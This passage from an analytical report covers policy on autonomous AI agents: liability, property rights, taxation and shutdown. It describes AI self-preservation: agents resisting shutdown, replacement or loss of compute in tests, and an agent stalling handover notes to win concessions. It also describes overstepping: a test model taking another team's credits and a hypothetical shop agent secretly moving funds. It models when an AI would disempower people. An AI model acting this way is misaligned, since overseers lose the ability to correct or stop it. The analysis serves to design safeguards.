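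*An Economy of AI Agents* also suggests that agents could be licensed, as doctors are, and required to have particular training before they work in finance or law. Lasting records of agents' past conduct would help buyers too, unless agents could erase or fake them.

### When nobody is left to sue

None of this achieves much if the operator has died, disappeared or never gave a name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that legal risk may not deter people who release an agent anonymously, whether as an experiment or out of malice. Suppose the shop's owner is gone and the only money left is the $8,000 in the agent's wallet. A victim who lost $500,000 could recover at most $8,000, even if a court could reach the wallet. The 1% risk would then cost the agent an average of $80 a year, compared with $5,000 for a solvent owner.

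Limited legal personhood is a possible remedy. People could sue the agent, courts could fine it, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside in advance for victims. Suppose insurance against the risk in the example cost $5,000 a year, or about $96 a week. The agent that earned $200 a week from blog posts would have $32 left after paying $168 for its computing, so it couldn't afford the premium. Compulsory insurance would therefore compensate victims and keep some agents from funding themselves, but it would also give those agents a reason to operate outside the law.

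*Self-Sovereign Agent* mainly warns that granting agents legal personhood could shield people from liability. A company could assign its riskiest work to an agent with a small bond and collect the profits, while victims could claim only the bond. The paper favours letting courts freeze or seize an agent's funds while keeping anyone who materially enables or profits from the agent liable, especially if they left out required safeguards.

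Hosting companies would be an obvious target for liability rules, because they are much easier to find than an anonymous founder. But a host that is liable for its customers' software may turn away harmless customers, and an agent can rent a server in a country without such rules.

Seizing money may not change an agent's behaviour. An agent that plans ahead may avoid an offence if it expects a fine, but a program that renews its contracts early only because its ancestors did will carry on until it can't pay. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a penalty also has little effect on a system that already expects people to switch it off.

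### Agents that make payments

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority called for tougher AI rules in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, 2026). In October it was planning a framework for AI agents in finance that would cover their identity, the authority customers delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In November it updated its guidance on agent products that may be offering regulated financial services (PYMNTS, *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity*, 2026).

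American lawmakers considered AI agents in September, along with stablecoins and other digital assets. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes the need to know who sent an agent and who takes responsibility when it moves money.

Delegated authority is particularly difficult for banks because they may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a banking conference that discussed this problem. One solution would be for customers to sign a mandate that the bank can check. If the shop's mandate allowed $500 a week to listed suppliers and no contract longer than a month, the bank would reject the two-year hosting contract, whatever reasons the agent gave for it.

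A mandate of this kind would limit what an agent can do with someone else's account, but not what it can do with a wallet whose key it holds.

### A right to own and to make contracts

Unlike the states that have ruled out AI personhood, Salib and Goldstein argue that capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They propose these rights to keep humans safe, so their argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. It applies to systems that people can no longer reliably control, but that would still face a serious risk if they fought people.

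They model the relationship as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, attacking means permanently disempowering people. The payoffs are:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | People 1,000, AI 1,000 | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | People 3,000, AI 3,000 |

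If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. People therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

A simple right not to be shut down could solve this only if there were enough to divide. People could let a compliant AI have 1,500 of their 5,000, which it would prefer to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were more destructive and left the winner with 3,999, no division of that amount would work, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would trust such a right, because people would be giving something up for as long as they honoured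 it and so would always be tempted to withdraw it.

Trade is different because both sides gain. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and courts can enforce it. Courts couldn't enforce a promise not to attack, because a successful attack might leave nobody to bring a case. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. If the shop agent could lawfully keep a tenth of any extra profit and spend it on its own projects, it would have less reason to take the $8,000 in secret.

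Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. That is too quick. If each exchange counts for δ times as much as the one before, trading for ever is worth

3/(1 − δ)

which is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. For an agent that makes one exchange a week, this means a yearly discount factor of about 0.97. The patient holder with a factor of 0.99 would trade. But if it also faced a 3% chance each year of being shut down, and cared only about what happened while it was running, it would behave as if its factor were 0.96 and would attack. More exchanges wouldn't help, because the later ones are worth almost nothing to it. The payoffs are only illustrative, and larger or more frequent trades would lower the threshold. Still, the argument works much better for an AI that expects to last.

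The AI's choice also depends on whether it trusts people. If it expects them to attack, it gets nothing by trading and 1,000 by attacking, so war remains a stable outcome even with contracts. When lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should trade only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to do the same. Salib and Goldstein accept that war and trade are both stable, so they suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are too weak to fight, because a concession that people don't yet need to make is a more convincing sign of good faith.

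People must also have something to sell. The hope that they will rests on comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could service its own computers in six minutes, but would lose $100 of research by doing so. Hiring a technician who takes an hour and charges $30 would still be the better choice. This no longer holds once the energy or land that the technician needs to live on is worth more to the AI than the technician's work. Salib and Goldstein concede this limit, which is close to Korinek's warning about scarcity.

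They would also attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to record how it uses its computing power, and the law might forbid it to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. An AI with property would have more reason to comply, because it could lose that property. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much it had helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

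### Property rights without human workers

The writer Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that human work will keep its value. He argues that if some AI systems robbed people, every other AI would have to wonder whether it was next, and investment would collapse. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the constitution to seize it, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. He argues that an AI that owned something would have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

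Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries is a difficult case for this view, because English property law survived it. A government can confiscate one group's property and stop there, and most other owners may know they don't belong to that group. Assadi discusses a similar case, the removal of the Cherokees from their land, and replies that it seriously harmed the United States because other tribes then found its offers hard to believe.

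He says the argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, if AI systems coordinate so well that they don't need to fear each other, or if they settle on property rights for AI systems only. He gives a software-driven explosion in ability a 5% to 10% chance. The last possibility seems the most worrying, since it might require only a visible distinction between two groups. Assadi thinks denying AI systems any rights would make that distinction important, and that they are more likely to respect human property if they join the economy gradually, in organisations that also include people.

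He also predicts that property rights would make companies work harder on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. If an AI could keep its wages, a company would recover its training costs only from an AI that wanted to hand the money over. This fits badly with his argument that property would give AIs a reason to defend the system, because an AI that hands over all its wages has no property to lose in a revolt. If the AI kept a small share, the company might still recover its costs, but it isn't obvious how small a share would still give the AI a reason to defend the system.

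### Losing influence lawfully

Even if property rights kept the peace, people could lose most of what they have without any AI breaking a law. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from a war and people could expect 8%, so a peaceful division would have to leave the AI with at least 72%.

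Jan Kulveit and five colleagues made a broader form of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and economies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens, even if no AI plots against anyone. Losing influence in one area also makes people more likely to lose it in another. For example, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less need to please voters, who then find it harder to get those companies regulated.

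Ownership by AI systems could speed this up, since a patient enough owner can lawfully go from a tiny share of wealth to half of it. Salib and Goldstein address the fear that society might be unable to take AI systems' rights back, and they expect people to unite and do so after a frightening event, such as a failed attempt to seize power. But a gradual loss of influence might never include such an event, and by the time people noticed the loss, many might depend on AI owners for their income.

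Denying AI systems property rights wouldn't prevent this either. Human owners could replace workers with AI just as thoroughly, and software can control wealth that legally belongs to a person or a company. Trammell and Patel also question whether people must lose political power once nobody needs their labour. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being useful. They also argue that people may be able to preserve democracy deliberately, much as office workers go to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit. But they acknowledge that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolt much more easily than past rulers could.

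### Taxes, caps and expiry dates

Some proposals limit accumulation directly, whoever the owner is. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. In the earlier example, a yearly tax of about 3% was enough to cancel the patient holder's advantage. An inheritance tax would miss a fund that lasts indefinitely, unless the law set a date for charging it. Britain already has a similar charge on many trusts, of up to 6% of their assets every ten years, though that is far less than 3% a year.

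A capital tax discourages saving, and in a fully automated economy less saving would also mean slower growth. The larger problem is that investors can move capital to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, that country holds twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade. If it earns 100%, this takes no more than a year. A country that raised its tax alone might therefore lose most of its tax base before the tax had much effect on inequality.

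A cap on what each agent may hold would be simpler, but an agent with a limit of $1 million could divide $10 million among ten copies. Enforcing the cap would therefore require a reliable register of which copies belong together. If only some countries adopted the cap, agents would move funds to the others, although the adopting countries could still apply it to assets within their borders, such as land.

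Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as American foundations must. Applying this rule to an AI that owns assets could do harm, because the AI might meet it by buying electricity and chips that people wanted. The rule would have to require that the money go to people.

An expiry date would limit how long a holder can accumulate assets. It would be modelled on the rule against perpetuities, which English courts developed to stop people from controlling property indefinitely after their deaths. The traditional rule requires a future interest in property to take effect, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the interest was created. Software has no natural lifespan, so a fixed term would be more suitable, such as the 125 years that now applies to most new English trusts. The patient holder that needed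 224 years to go from 0.1% of all wealth to half would have only about 4.5% after 125 years, and less than 0.5% after 50.

The end date makes no difference if the money then goes to a successor with the same goal. An agent that knows the date also has a reason to move the money before then, as the shop agent did when it expected the owner's cancellation.

Partly to attract trust business, many American states have abolished or weakened the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that roughly $100 billion in trust funds had moved to the states that abolished it. A fund run by software would probably be at least as likely to move if only some places kept such a rule.

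### Income, reserved property and steering

Korinek lists three policies for an economy in which people and machines compete for resources in fixed supply, such as land. The policies are a subsistence income for people, property that only people may hold, and efforts to steer technology.

A subsistence income would let people keep buying food and energy after machines took their jobs. Korinek notes that technology may reduce the amount they need. But if machines or their owners bid up the price of land, a fixed payment would buy less food every year, so it would have to rise with the cost of living.

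A country could pay for this on its own by taxing land, because owners can't move land abroad. But the tax can't exceed what the land earns, and Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources. In an economy 20 times as productive as today's, 5% would equal all of today's income. In a less productive economy, or a country with little valuable land, the tax might not raise nearly enough.

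Reserving property for people would stop machines from outbidding them. For example, if only people could own farmland, and the law also covered companies and leases, a data centre's owner couldn't outbid a farmer for a rented field. Of the proposed rules, this one would work best if only one country adopted it, because land can't be moved abroad. Its weak point is enforcement, because a person could own the field and use it however an AI agent recommended. The law would probably have to restrict how land is used as well as who owns it. The country would also give up any extra output the machines could have produced there.

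Steering might mean funding technology that makes workers more productive, or that needs less land and energy. Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to try to keep human labour essential to production for ever. A country that tried alone would also face competition from fully automated countries. Technology that eases scarcity is more promising, because cheap new sources of energy would help a country's people even if no other country followed, at least until machines had multiplied enough to use the extra supply.

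### Making systems accept shutdown

Companies can also try to build systems that don't resist being stopped. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In the budget test, GLM-5.1 took another team's 500 credits, whereas a model that followed this code would have reported the shortfall.

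The code is meant to stop a model from reasoning that, because survival would help with its task, it should resist shutdown or replacement. But a written rule doesn't guarantee obedience. In one of the replacement tests, a model told to accept its replacement still showed self-preservation bias in 32% of cases. Microsoft hasn't yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. An obedient model also needs a way to identify who is entitled to give it orders. Otherwise, a thief with the owner's password could order the shop agent to hand over the account and shut down.

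A safer arrangement would add controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. The bank could have the power to freeze the agent's money, and the hosting company could separately cut off its computing. If each control fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. The failures aren't independent if the agent answers email from both companies and can tell them the same convincing story. In SurvAIval, agents resisted losing access or computing power more often than they resisted shutdown, which is a good reason not to ask the agent to carry out either step itself.

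These controls conflict with the case for giving AI systems property rights. An AI has little reason to trade peacefully for money that people can take back whenever they like. One compromise would let people freeze the money immediately in an emergency but require a court to find a serious breach before anyone could confiscate it. People could then stop a dangerous agent quickly, and the agent would still have a reason to follow the rules.

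### Retirement instead of deletion

An AI agent has less reason to resist being retired if its weights are kept. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which costs around $50 a month to store. The company would save very little by breaking this promise, so it is easier to believe than a promise of the right to stay switched on, which Salib and Goldstein reject.

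The tests give some reason to expect that promising to archive an agent instead of deleting it would reduce resistance to shutdown, since agents blocked the required step half as often when they faced restriction instead of deletion. In a version of Thornley's example, an agent values staying on at 8 and deletion at 3, and can cut the chance of a shutdown from 50% to 10% by giving up 1 unit of value. Interfering gains it 0.4 × (8 − 3) = 2, so it interferes. If the owner promises to archive it, and it values that at 6, interfering gains it only 0.4 × (8 − 6) = 0.8, which is less than the 1 it gives up. The promise would have little effect on an agent that resists shutdown for the sake of its task.

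Concessions may also reward resistance. Suppose the owner plans to delete the shop agent, the agent delays the handover notes, and the owner then offers to archive it in return for the notes. Any later agent that reads the shop's records can learn that stalling wins concessions. If a developer trains new models on such episodes, or if owners bring back only the agents they archived, the habit of stalling could spread even to agents that never read the records.

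The owner can avoid this by promising every agent the same treatment before any of them resists. Excluding agents that misbehave would punish resistance, but it would also give an agent that had already broken a rule more reason to hide what it had done, because it would face deletion if caught. It may be better to archive every agent, since storage is cheap, and let an agent's conduct affect only whether anyone runs it again or trusts it with money.
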